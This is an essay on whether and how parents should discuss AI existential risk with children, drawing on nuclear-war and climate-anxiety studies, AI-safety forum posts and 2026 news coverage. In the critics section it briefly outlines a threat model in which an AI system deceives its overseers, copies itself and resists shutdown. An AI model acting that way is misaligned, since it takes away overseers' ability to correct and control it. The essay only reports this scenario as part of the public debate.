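# Whether and how parents should talk to their children about AI existential risk

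## The question, and what earlier fears of nuclear war and climate change taught

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Some parents think this could happen within their children's lifetimes, and they have to decide whether, when and how to tell them. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A parent can be certain that a sixteen-year-old deserves an honest answer and have no idea what to tell a six-year-old. Even when telling a child is the right decision, the conversation can go badly if the parent is in tears.

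In discussions of the risk, "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to such a disaster, and "timelines" means their estimate of how soon AI far more capable than humans will arrive. Both estimates affect the parent's choice. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and timelines of fifty years can treat the subject much as other parents treat asteroids. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% and timelines of five years expects such AI to arrive before a child now in primary school is old enough to drive, and thinks it as likely as not that AI will lead to disaster.

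Expert estimates of the risk don't help parents much. In 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly of human extinction, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also included the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

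However large the risk is, a parent also needs to know how hearing about it affects a child. No published study appears to have tested this for AI risk. The closest evidence concerns two earlier threats to everyone, nuclear war and climate change.

### Nuclear war

Research on children and nuclear weapons came in two waves, one in the early 1960s and one from the late 1970s. During the first, Escalona (1964) granted that if nuclear war is a real possibility, a preoccupation with its psychology is trivial, like soothing the children in a burning house while letting the fire burn. This objection has some force against researchers but less against parents, most of whom cannot prevent a nuclear war and still have children who ask about it.

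The second burst of research began when the psychiatrist William Beardslee and his colleague John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 high-school students in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. Most of the students had some concern about the nuclear threat, and a number were afraid. They had learned about it mainly from the media and school, and much less from their parents. Beardslee (1986) acknowledges in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* that this first study is weak evidence. The sample was not systematic, and the students could tell what the researchers were looking for because every question concerned nuclear matters.

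Later surveys corrected both faults. Jerald Bachman and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 high school seniors each spring from 1976 to 1982, at about 130 schools chosen to represent the United States. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2% to 31.2% over that period. By 1982, about 36% of girls and 35% of boys agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime. So roughly a third of American seniors held something like what is now called a high p(doom). Yet most seniors that year also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

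In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 Californian students, aged 11 to 19, a list of 20 possible worries that included nuclear war, to see how it ranked against ordinary worries. Nuclear war came third, after a parent's death and bad grades, and 58% of the students were worried or very worried about it. Of the students, 51% had never talked to their parents about nuclear war, and another 39.4% had done so only a few times.

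Surprisingly, the most worried students scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, had talked with their parents more often, and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. A second sample of 250 suburban students gave the same result. Talking to parents may have protected these children, but a confident child may also be readier to raise a frightening subject, and families that talk about nuclear war probably talk about most other things too. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a survey taken on one day.

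Surveys in other countries also found little discussion at home. Of 917 Swedish teenagers, 63% seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries, and 46% thought that adults cared very little about the nuclear threat. In Toronto, families discussed nuclear war less than they discussed unemployment or job plans. Toronto students who felt afraid almost every day believed more strongly than their classmates that they could influence politics, while those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness. Teenagers whose parents kept quiet still learned about the subject from television, and the silence may have given them the impression that adults did not care.

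Eric Chivian and colleagues surveyed 293 Soviet children at two summer camps in 1983. These children seemed to discuss nuclear war at home more than American children did, and they knew more about it. 75% of them thought it could be prevented, compared with 25% of the American children. But one of the camps took children picked for outstanding achievement, and nearly all of them had been through official peace education, so their optimism may owe as much to Soviet schooling as to anything their parents did.

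The psychiatrist Robert Coles doubted that the worry was widespread. After long interviews, he concluded that deep concern was largely confined to the children of upper-class parents active in the nuclear movement. If so, children were learning the fear from their parents. Bachman's figures count against this, since students who didn't plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did. For children under 11, the evidence on either side was little more than anecdotes from clinics and classrooms.

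Beardslee knew of no study showing that the nuclear threat caused serious psychological damage, and of no large study that had looked for it. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) looked for such harm in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. In the six weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, pupils at ten Finnish high schools filled in a questionnaire with many questions, including how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Of these pupils, 47% agreed to a follow-up. In 1995 the researchers sent them the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test for anxiety, depression and similar problems, and counted a score of 5 or more as a sign of a common mental disorder. They excluded people who had already used mental health services by 1991, which left 626 participants, whose average age at the start had been 16.8.

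In 1995, 24% of those who had not feared nuclear war at all reached that score, compared with 42% of those who had feared it at least once a week. After the researchers adjusted for trait anxiety (a general disposition to feel anxious) and immature defences such as denial and acting out, weekly fear was still associated with about double the odds of disorder (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3.2). Less frequent fear was not clearly linked to disorder.

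This is not a reason for parents to keep quiet. Poikolainen and colleagues measured how often teenagers felt afraid, not who had told them about nuclear weapons, how, or at what age. Nearly every Finnish sixteen-year-old in 1990 knew about the bomb, mostly from the mass media, so the study has no comparison group of teenagers who hadn't been told. The 24% and the 42% had much the same news but reacted to it differently. Teenagers who dreaded nuclear war every week may also have been prone to dread something else instead. High trait anxiety predicted later disorder more strongly than fear of war did, with more than four times the odds.

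The researchers reply that adjusting for such traits lowered their odds ratio only slightly, from 2.27 to about 2, and they take this as a sign that no important confounder remains. This is a fair argument about the traits they measured, but it cannot rule out an unmeasured one, such as a parent's own anxiety. They also leave open whether frequent fear causes disorder or only marks an existing vulnerability. In either case, a child who is frightened every week needs attention.

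### Climate change

In the best-known climate survey, published in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said that their feelings about it harmed their daily life, according to the summary in *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*. *How children make sense of climate change*, a 2023 study of parents and children, reports that 56% of respondents to the same survey believed that "humanity is doomed". That belief is about as close as climate research comes to the idea a parent would convey by telling a child about AI existential risk.

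The survey also found that more distressed respondents were more likely to feel that governments had failed and betrayed young people. It could not show which came first. The survey is now five years old, and most respondents were adults.

Much more research has followed without settling the matter. Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026), in *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, reviewed 51 studies with more than 251,000 participants in 29 countries. Estimates of the share of young people with climate anxiety (persistent worry or distress about climate change and its effect on one's future) or closely related forms of distress ranged from 18% to 90%, mostly because research teams define and measure it differently. Across the studies, more anxiety tended to go with lower well-being and more symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety.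 But 41 of the 51 studies measured everything at a single point in time, and the review leaves open whether worry about the climate lowers young people's mood or low mood makes them more likely to worry about the climate.

The review also found little evidence about small children. Nearly all the studies included people aged 15 to 19. Three included children between six and nine, and none included children under six. The climate research therefore can't guide a parent wondering about a five-year-old, just as the nuclear research forty years earlier couldn't guide parents.

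### Three ways of coping

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala studies what young people do with their worry, which is more useful to the parent of a worried child than counts of how many children worry. The older theory of coping, from Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, distinguished dealing with a problem from dealing with the feelings it causes. Ojala's studies of climate change found three ways of coping, and *How do young people cope with climate change?* (Ojala, 2025) illustrates them in young people's own words.

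Problem-focused coping means learning about the problem and acting on it. One child read a climate book full of things that children can do. One teenager, when scared, tried to get their parents to take the bus to work. De-emphasising means denying the threat or playing it down, for example by saying that nothing will happen because Sweden is a safe country, or that it will happen after we are dead. Meaning-focused coping means finding grounds for hope, trust or purpose while living with a worry that one cannot remove. A child might take heart because scientists are working hard on the problem, or because more people now understand it. Some of the hope was defiant, such as that of a university student who did not believe in living as a pessimist.

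Psychologists first described meaning-focused coping in people under strains that no action could end, such as caring for a dying partner. Ojala argues that climate change resembles this from a child's point of view. A twelve-year-old can cycle to school every day and the problem will still be there.

In *How do children cope with global climate change?*, Ojala (2012) surveyed 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds in their classrooms, without their teachers present, to test whether the three ways of coping differ in their effects. The children rated how well statements such as "I trust scientists to come up with a solution in the future" or "I think that the problem is exaggerated" described what they thought or did when reminded of climate change. They also answered questions about their behaviour, whether they felt able to help, and how anxious or low they had felt in the past week. The table gives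 the main correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Way of coping | Feeling able to help | Environmental behaviour | Anxious or low mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-focused | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Meaning-focused | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| De-emphasising | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

The right-hand column counts against the idea that acting on a problem relieves worry about it. Children who put more effort into the problem felt slightly worse, and children who played it down felt slightly better. The link between problem-focused coping and low mood disappeared once Ojala controlled for how much each child worried about the climate. Looking into the problem may increase children's worry, which then lowers their mood. But as Ojala points out, the result fits equally well with anxious children being more likely to look for something to do.

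Meaning-focused coping was the only one of the three that went with both more engagement and better mood. It also seemed to protect the mood of children who were more problem-focused. Among children who did little meaning-focused coping, those who were more problem-focused had clearly lower moods (a standardised slope of 0.44), but among children who did a lot of it, the slope fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Optimism about the climate showed much the same pattern. Ojala therefore advises teachers to encourage children to act and also to give them reasons for hope and trust, without asking them to be naive about either.

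These effects are small. With a correlation of −0.12, meaning-focused coping accounts for between one and two per cent of the differences in low mood between children, and the model that contains the buffering effect accounts for 11%. A cheerful temperament or a happy home could produce both the hope and the good mood. Ojala also collected the answers in late 2009, and in a Swedish survey from that year 70% of children said they worried little or not at all about climate change. In *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*, a 2026 paper based on interviews in the Galápagos, 70% expressed fear or worry. Meaning-focused coping may suit mildly worried children but not be enough for frightened ones.

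Ojala (2013), in *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, found the same three ways of coping in 321 Swedish teenagers, with similar links to behaviour and to feeling able to help.

The study closest to the parent's question is *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change* (2019). Ojala and Bengtsson asked 705 older teenagers how they coped with climate change and how their fathers, mothers and friends talked with them about problems in society. Teenagers who described supportive, solution-oriented talk did more problem-focused and meaning-focused coping, while those who described dismissive talk full of doom and gloom coped more by de-emphasising climate change. Talk with fathers mattered particularly for de-emphasising and problem-focused coping.

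A parent who dismisses the subject and one who despairs about it may seem much the same to a teenager, because neither leaves anything to discuss. For a parent with a high p(doom), this link between dismissiveness and gloom is the most relevant finding in the climate literature. It suggests that sharing a bleak view in a gloomy way could push a child towards not thinking about the subject at all.

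However, this only suggests that how parents talk affects how teenagers cope. The teenagers reported both the talk and the coping, so a gloomy teenager may remember gloomier conversations than the parents would. Parents may also be responding to their child, because it is easier to talk about solutions with a son who has already joined a campaign than with one who is uninterested. Ojala and Bengtsson fitted a statistical model in which talk shapes coping and coping shapes behaviour, but that order is an assumption of the model, not something it proves.

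A parent's feelings may affect a child whatever the parent says. In *The ClimaQ Study*, a 2025 survey of Greek parents, those who were very worried about the climate had nearly eight times the odds of reporting a worried child. The confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 36, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher. Very worried parents may also overestimate their children's worry. Three-quarters of the parents said they discussed their concerns with their children at least quite often, but fewer than a third said their children did the same.

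An experiment could separate the effect of what parents say from the effects of what they feel and what their children were already like. Researchers have run randomised trials on young people's feelings about the climate, including *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025), which used a brief "selfie" video. But a video is much easier to assign at random than the way a parent talks at home.

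## Parents in the AI safety community debate whether to tell, 2022 to 2025

Some parents in the AI safety community have had to make this choice without such an experiment. The community includes the researchers, forum writers and readers who took AI existential risk seriously before the wider public did. Many of them write on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, or on the EA Forum, which is for supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Parents on these sites have written a good deal about their own fear and about whether to have children, but they seem to have written much less about what to tell the children they already have. Most of that discussion comes from one paragraph of advice in 2023, the comments under it, and an essay from 2024.

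### Mowshowitz's advice

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) answered questions from people who feared that AI would soon kill everyone. He thought this very likely unless people first solved some extremely difficult problems. One question was whether parents should talk to their kids about the substantial chance that they won't grow up. Mowshowitz said he would not hide this from his own children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thought it unhelpful to tell a child "you may not get to grow up". He also thought that sitting children down for a talk, as parents do about drugs, was "only going to distress them to no purpose".

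Mowshowitz offered no evidence about the distress, and the nuclear surveys don't settle the question. His argument depends more on the words "to no purpose", and his next answer suggests what he would count as a purpose. Asked whether to tell a dying grandmother that there probably isn't a heaven, he said he wouldn't lie if she asked. If she didn't ask, and the belief wasn't affecting her decisions or making her experience worse, he thought raising the subject would be cruel. He would also consider whether she was someone who would want to know.

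Mowshowitz spends much of the post arguing that a normal life is worth living even for someone with a high p(doom), because a normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will be anxious now and stuck later. He repeats a story that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to be dead. A fourteen-year-old who stops doing homework because of AI is also betting against a normal future, but has no salary to fall back on. So a parent who tells a child about the risk also has to explain why school still matters.

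When the post appeared on LessWrong, one reader asked Mowshowitz to be more concrete about how and when he would present this information to his kids. The reader knew of no worked-out policy. Someone without children replied that every child learns about death, and that any child might not get to grow up. To a child, the commenter added, extinction is not so different from nuclear war or even ordinary war, which many children have had to face.

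This comparison is useful but limited. Parents who explain death can usually add that it is a long way off and that other people will still be there to look after the child. Parents who explain a distant war can say that the fighting is far away. A parent who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years can't honestly offer any of these comforts. Another LessWrong thread, *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, contains a similar objection. One participant compared AI with the centuries when half of all children died before adulthood. Another answered that a separate 50% risk to each child is different from a single 50% risk to all of them at once.

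A mother then said she hadn't had the conversation with her children because they hadn't asked. She thought young children mainly mind dying themselves and being separated from people they love, so "everyone else would be dead too" might add little. She thought there might even be some comfort in everyone going together. One of her children had learned at about four how the dinosaurs died out, and afterwards sometimes looked out of the window for an asteroid. The girl didn't seem disturbed in the way an adult would be. Learning about death in general had led to some tears at bedtime and few other obvious effects.

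An eight-year-old in the family had asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. The father said definitely not, because if you're alive, humans aren't extinct yet. The child said this didn't make them feel better.

The father's answer is true by definition and tells the eight-year-old nothing about the danger, which the child apparently noticed. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that some children can recognise an evasion well before they can follow an argument about AI. The four-year-old at the window pictured the danger without much dread. A parent who has seen a child stay calm at four may be unprepared for how the same child reacts a few years later.

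### What Julia Wise's family says

Julia Wise's *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) describes bringing up children in "some kind of twilight world" that might soon become much darker or much brighter. The girl who watched for asteroids appears again in it, so the mother in the comments the year before was almost certainly Wise.

Wise begins her section on what she and her husband say to the children with "Not a lot." They had occasionally talked about AI risk, and somewhat more about the risk from biology, but the children didn't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through. Wise thought the children were more viscerally worried about climate change and the loss of panda habitats because they had heard more about those outside the family.

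If children pick up their fears outside the home, as they did with nuclear war, a parent who says little protects them only while they hear little about AI risk elsewhere. Saying little seems to have worked in Wise's family in 2024, when pandas were getting more attention than AI.

The parents' "not a lot" included asking their older children whether it was fair to create lives that might be cut short. The children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. This is some evidence that children can discuss the idea without becoming very distressed. It is weak evidence about how they feel, because a child whose mother asks whether it was all right to have been born is under some pressure to say yes.

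Wise held back partly because she doubted her own forecast. She did not want to be "a crackpot" who failed to prepare her children for a fairly normal future because she wrongly believed something strange was about to happen. Many groups in history have mistakenly expected the end of the world. She compared today's parents to families in 1750 who were training their children as blacksmiths and shoemakers. Factories were coming, but it would have been premature to stop teaching those trades.

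So her children went to the local public school. She did try to lean "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper sings. The family travelled more, even when it meant missing school, and she gave the children more hugs and more of the things they enjoyed. A parent can do all this without telling a child that life might be short, and if the forecast is wrong, the children will have missed some school but enjoyed the holidays. Mowshowitz also favoured moving some pleasures earlier, but he warned that living only for the present feels empty within a year.

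Wise ended with a passage that C. S. Lewis published in 1948. If an atomic bomb is going to destroy us, Lewis wrote, let it find us working, reading, bathing the children or playing darts with friends, and not "huddled together like frightened sheep". Wise found the passage useful but thought it didn't do justice to trying hard to prevent the disaster. A commenter suspected that many of the hibakusha, the survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and their children would find it oversimplified or plainly wrong. Lewis writes as if the bomb either ends everything or doesn't fall, but survivors had to live with burns, illness and the deaths of relatives. Wise had acknowledged that her own reasoning assumed the worst case was death rather than continued suffering.

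Another commenter read Lewis as supporting silence. The commenter generally avoided mentioning AI around his girlfriend, who had become very anxious while listening to a podcast about it, and he didn't expect his own work to make any difference. But Lewis was addressing adults who already knew about the bomb. His advice on living with that knowledge doesn't settle whether a parent should share it with a child.

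A LessWrong curator with a three-month-old baby picked out Wise's essay for wider attention and listed some open questions. One was how to ensure a child's psychological wellbeing if you tell them honestly that you think imminent extinction is likely. None of the replies to the essay answers this question.

### Parents' feelings and children's feelings

Some of what other parents wrote helps with the curator's question, though they were mostly writing about themselves. One parent wrote the EA Forum post *Feelings about the end of the world* after *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, left them in tears. Imagining their own death too made the thought of their husband's death slightly less painful. It didn't help with their son, because they couldn't bear that he might not reach adulthood. They avoided looking too hard at the future for fear of breaking.

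This is almost the reverse of Wise's guess that young children might find some comfort in everyone dying together. The parent mourns the man the boy would have become, but a small child has little idea of that man. A parent's horror may therefore be a poor guide to what a six-year-old would feel, though it is much more useful for predicting how the conversation would go. If Ojala and Bengtsson's finding about gloomy talk on climate change also applies to AI, a parent who expects to break down should probably talk to another adult first.

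In the thread about having children, the person asking feared that the joy of childhood was "inextricable from a sense of hope for the future". Parents disagreed, some strongly. One, who had a toddler, remembered that childhood happiness came from books and games, with no thought of the future. Another, who was about to have a child and had worked for years at research organisations where people were especially pessimistic about AI, called the claim extremely wrong about children in general.

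They are probably right about small children. However, as far as these adults report, no one had told them as children that there might be no future. Their memories show that a child can be happy without thinking about the long term, but not how a child feels after a parent has said that it may not exist. They are also less reassuring about teenagers, who spend much of their time at school preparing for the future.

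A father of a two-year-old replied to *Feelings about the end of the world* in a calmer tone. He lectured on global catastrophes and thought about the danger every day. But he thought his son was more likely than not to reach old age, and the boy had already survived worse odds in neonatal intensive care. He was also encouraged by how many people were working on the problem. This is meaning-focused coping, and a parent could say most of it to a child. But a parent with a p(doom) of 80% would be lying if they told their child that they would probably reach old age.

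People in the community have found it hard to tell even other adults. In *How to explain AI risk/EA concepts to family and friends*, someone who had alarmed their mother asked for less sensational material, and a commenter guessed that a direct explanation excites about 20% of people and will "freak out the other 80%". *A personal letter on transformative AI*, from 2026, is by someone who had worked on AI risk at the funder Coefficient Giving for a couple of years before starting to feel viscerally that transformative AI was likely and could come very soon, a change they called a really difficult emotional experience. If a professional takes that long to absorb the idea, one talk with a child is unlikely to be enough.

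Liron Shapira is open about the subject with his seven-year-old son, whom he invited to share his p(doom) on a May 2026 livestream, *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate*. The boy's appearance shows that a family can treat the subject as ordinary conversation, but not how much he understood, and a seven-year-old's estimate can rest on little except what adults have told him.

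### Silence, waiting to be asked, or raising it

The case for saying nothing is strongest with small children. They can't prevent the disaster, the parent's forecast may be wrong, and the parent can't take back what they've said. But children hear things elsewhere, and parents can't always hide their feelings. A parent who keeps quiet out of love may seem not to care, as adults did to many Swedish teenagers in the nuclear survey. Silence can also protect the parent more than the child. *Feelings about the end of the world* gives horror as the biggest reason for not talking about it, along with not wanting to upset others.

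Mowshowitz roughly favors answering only when asked, which is close to what Wise's family did. The parent never lies, and the child decides how much to hear. But a child has to know enough to ask. Jake Halpern's *Raising Kids in the Shadow of Doom*, an essay about parenthood rather than AI, describes how his wife Kasia lost her father when she was ten. He was living in France and had cancer, and no one told Kasia or her brother that he was ill, so his death came as a complete shock. A rule of answering when asked would not have helped her, because she had no reason to ask. Some children also keep quiet because they can see that a subject upsets their parents.

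Kasia now favours almost complete transparency. "I just want to protect the kids from feeling unprepared", she told Halpern. When their sons were toddlers and asked about death, he hesitated, while she explained that she and their father would die, and someday the boys would too. The boys cried. Her experience is the best argument here for raising a frightening subject before a child asks, and it may persuade parents who believe the danger is close.

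The comparison with cancer is weaker than it looks, though, because Kasia's father was certainly ill, while AI extinction is a disputed possibility with no date. Had Kasia known, she could have written to her father or visited him. A child who hears about AI extinction at six has no particular person to say goodbye to, and could spend decades preparing for something that never happens. Six-year-olds also can't make much sense of probabilities, and may hear "there's a one in ten chance" as "it will happen" or "it won't".

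### What the child could decide differently

Mowshowitz's answer about the grandmother suggests choosing between these policies by asking what the child would do differently after hearing about the risk. It is hard to name anything a six-year-old would do differently. The parents choose the school, the holidays and how much to save, and they can take the risk into account in these choices without explaining it, as Wise did. This favours waiting until a six-year-old asks.

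For a sixteen-year-old choosing a course of study, it helps to separate the possibility that AI may transform work from the possibility that it may kill everyone. The first plainly bears on what to study. In April 2026, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei wrote to his children about it in *A letter to our kids on handling the coming hurricane of change* (VandeHei, 2026). He advised them to use AI better than their peers and to work on writing clearly, thinking clearly and learning fast when their latest skill becomes obsolete. If they did all this, he wrote, there was "zero chance" that they wouldn't eventually succeed. A parent with a high p(doom) could give the same advice but couldn't promise that their children would eventually succeed.

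Wise, too, thought that once teenagers are moving towards a career, it is probably worth looking at which ones are harder to automate. A friend advised her not to let children build their self-image too much around a career. Specific tips go out of date quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz favoured, on the margin, learning to code over learning something else, a choice that looks much less safe at the end of 2026.

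The risk of extinction changes fewer choices than one might expect, because if everyone dies it makes no difference whether a student chose history or engineering. It matters mainly when one path takes much longer than another to bring benefits. Suppose a student is choosing between medicine, which takes about ten years to reach independent practice, and a three-year degree. If the chance of disaster over the next ten years is 10%, spread evenly, the student has a 10% chance of never reaching independent practice and about a 3% chance of never finishing the shorter degree. For most people, talents and interests should outweigh that difference. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the figures become 50% and about 19%, and a student who only slightly prefers medicine might reasonably choose the shorter degree.

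The information could also lead a teenager to work on preventing the disaster, by studying machine learning or public policy. This is probably the most important decision it could affect. A parent should pass on a warning from Mowshowitz, who thinks that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on making it more capable, and that this makes the danger worse.

By this test, there is a good case for raising the subject with a sixteen-year-old before they choose, particularly if the parent's estimate is high or the teenager is drawn to AI or to a career that requires long training. The parent should offer more than their estimate. Mowshowitz tells anyone whose major decisions depend on the question to work out their own view instead of adopting his. A sixteen-year-old can start by reading both someone who agrees with the parent and someone who disagrees.

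The test leaves out some good reasons for telling. People often want to know things they can't act on, as Mowshowitz recognised when he asked whether the person would want to know. A six-year-old who keeps finding a parent in tears may need an explanation even though the child has nothing to decide. The quiet approach that suits small children also becomes harder to defend as they grow up. An extra holiday wrongs nobody, but a parent who steers a teenager away from medicine because of a forecast they never mention has made the teenager's decision for them.

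## Autumn 2026: the worry reaches ordinary families

For most of the time that parents on LessWrong were debating what to tell their children about AI existential risk, the children were unlikely to hear about it from anyone else. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that was no longer focused on the subject. More than 30,000 people had signed an open letter a few years earlier demanding a pause in AI development, but since then people had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their kids' birthday parties. By September 2026 the subject was all over the news, mainly because of one resignation.

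### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he feared that AI could spiral out of control and destroy humanity. Coxon, 27, worked on pre-training, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Daily Wire, he had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. In his resignation post on X, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that senior people at the labs chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

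Then people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to want what their makers intend. In his reply to Coxon, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction, or something similarly bad, could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

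Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes this partly to researchers and the public hearing a number like 10% differently. Inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built before, while to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. By 17 September the claim had reached the website of a San Diego television station, which carried *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026).

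Hinton and others had been giving estimates similar to Hubinger's for years. But parents could no longer tell a teenager that only a few people on the internet believed this, because some of the people building the technology had just said it in public.

### The critics

Plenty of people thought Coxon was wrong. The technology writer Nathan Hamiel called the claim "absolutely preposterous". In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), he argues that it depends on superintelligence, which doesn't exist, and on AI rapidly improving itself, for which he saw no evidence. He thinks films have made the story seem plausible to people, and that AI companies like it because a product that could wipe out humanity must be powerful and therefore worth investing in.

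Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so suspicion about its motives is reasonable, though a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. The suspicion applies less to Coxon, who had quit and was accusing both of his former employers of irresponsibility.

Hamiel's point about technology that doesn't exist is weaker than it sounds, because any warning given in time will be about something that hasn't happened yet. Axios also describes large leaps over the previous year in AI's ability to work on its own, attack computer systems and speed up AI research. Hamiel's best advice is to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. The standard answers are that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon, or that a system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. But these are outlines that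 leave out most of the steps between a system escaping control and human extinction.

Hamiel also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction but "could not rule out the possibility". He takes this as a sign that the probability is tiny, but the finding is not evidence for a tiny probability or for one of 10%. A parent who has followed the argument this far may still have no settled estimate, and a fourteen-year-old who has seen Coxon's post will probably ask them Hamiel's question.

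### The parents in the news

On 28 September, CNN published *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a report on parents who had taken the warnings personally. It opens with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, DC, who had left her job as a researcher at the Brookings Institution to start an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs. Kinder was walking home from the school drop-off, scrolling through posts by AI insiders, when she stopped abruptly, a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. She already knew more than most people about how AI might disrupt society, but that doesn't seem to have lessened the shock.

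*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the CNN report, describes another mother, Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia. She thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child, but when her son was born three and a half years ago, she wasn't thinking about superintelligent computers. Now fear of them is constantly on her mind, and she feels that a group of people is holding everyone hostage. Other mothers were looking for support in online forums and asking what it meant to have brought children into such a world. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise recalls that a friend's parents took a similar question to their priest in the 1980s.

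Kalaycı's summary contains no conversation between a parent and a child about AI existential risk. Kinder and Black both express their own fear, and the two children whose ages are known are three and four. Few people on either side of the LessWrong debate would have told a child that young about the risk. These cases are good evidence that the worry has spread beyond the AI safety community, but they provide almost no information about what the newly worried parents tell their children.

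Some of them turned to campaigning. One mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to urge her representatives to stop AI development. Kinder wants mothers to organise and has proposed a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

Campaigning may help a frightened parent, and if the danger is real it may help everyone. But it also makes the subject nearly impossible to avoid at home. A seven-year-old will want to know why Mum is going to Washington, and will stop believing the trip is "for work" after seeing her placard. Robert Coles found deep fear of nuclear war among the children of activists, so a campaigner's child is likely to notice. Parents who plan to campaign should first decide what to tell their children.

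It is hard to know how many parents share the fear. Kalaycı mentions a new poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI could pose a serious threat to humanity's existence, but doesn't name the pollster or give the wording of the question. The figure covers Americans in general, not just parents, and people can agree that something "could" be a serious threat without worrying about it. In the Chicago suburb of Northbrook, the newspaper columnist Neil Steinberg found one neighbour who confided that she was very worried and another who was storing freeze-dried food. Steinberg himself was less convinced, as his title, *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, suggests.

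### Talking about something else

Some writers thought parents should tell their children something quite different. In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, an opinion essay for TIME, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) warned that people could become so absorbed in what might go wrong with AI "that we stop paying attention to what is beginning to go right".

They have a point about children, because a child who hears only about catastrophe gets a lopsided picture of a technology that will probably be part of every job they ever do. Ojala's research on meaning-focused coping also supports giving children grounds for hope. But the hope in her questionnaires was mostly about the threat itself, which is different from good news about what AI can do. A ten-year-old who asks whether AI will kill everyone, and hears that it may help to cure cancer, can fairly reply that this doesn't answer the question. Used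 that way, the good news becomes a form of de-emphasising the threat, so it works better after an honest answer.

A psychologist writing for ParentMap also sets the doomsday scenarios aside, but for another reason. The psychologist admits to finding the warnings of AI pioneers slightly terrifying, but tells parents to concentrate on what their child is doing with chatbots in the bedroom right now. This priority is sensible, since parents can do something about a chatbot, but it leaves the child who has already heard the warnings without an answer.

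### How much families talk about AI

Most families don't seem to talk about AI much. *Half of Parents Have Said Nothing About AI* (Levenstrong, 2026) reports that 61% of young people say their parents rarely or never talk to them about it, and 53% say the same of their teachers. Levenstrong, who writes a newsletter about faith and technology, gives no source for either figure, so it is unclear how old these young people were or exactly what they were asked. He adds that when adults do raise AI, they nearly always want to talk about homework and cheating.

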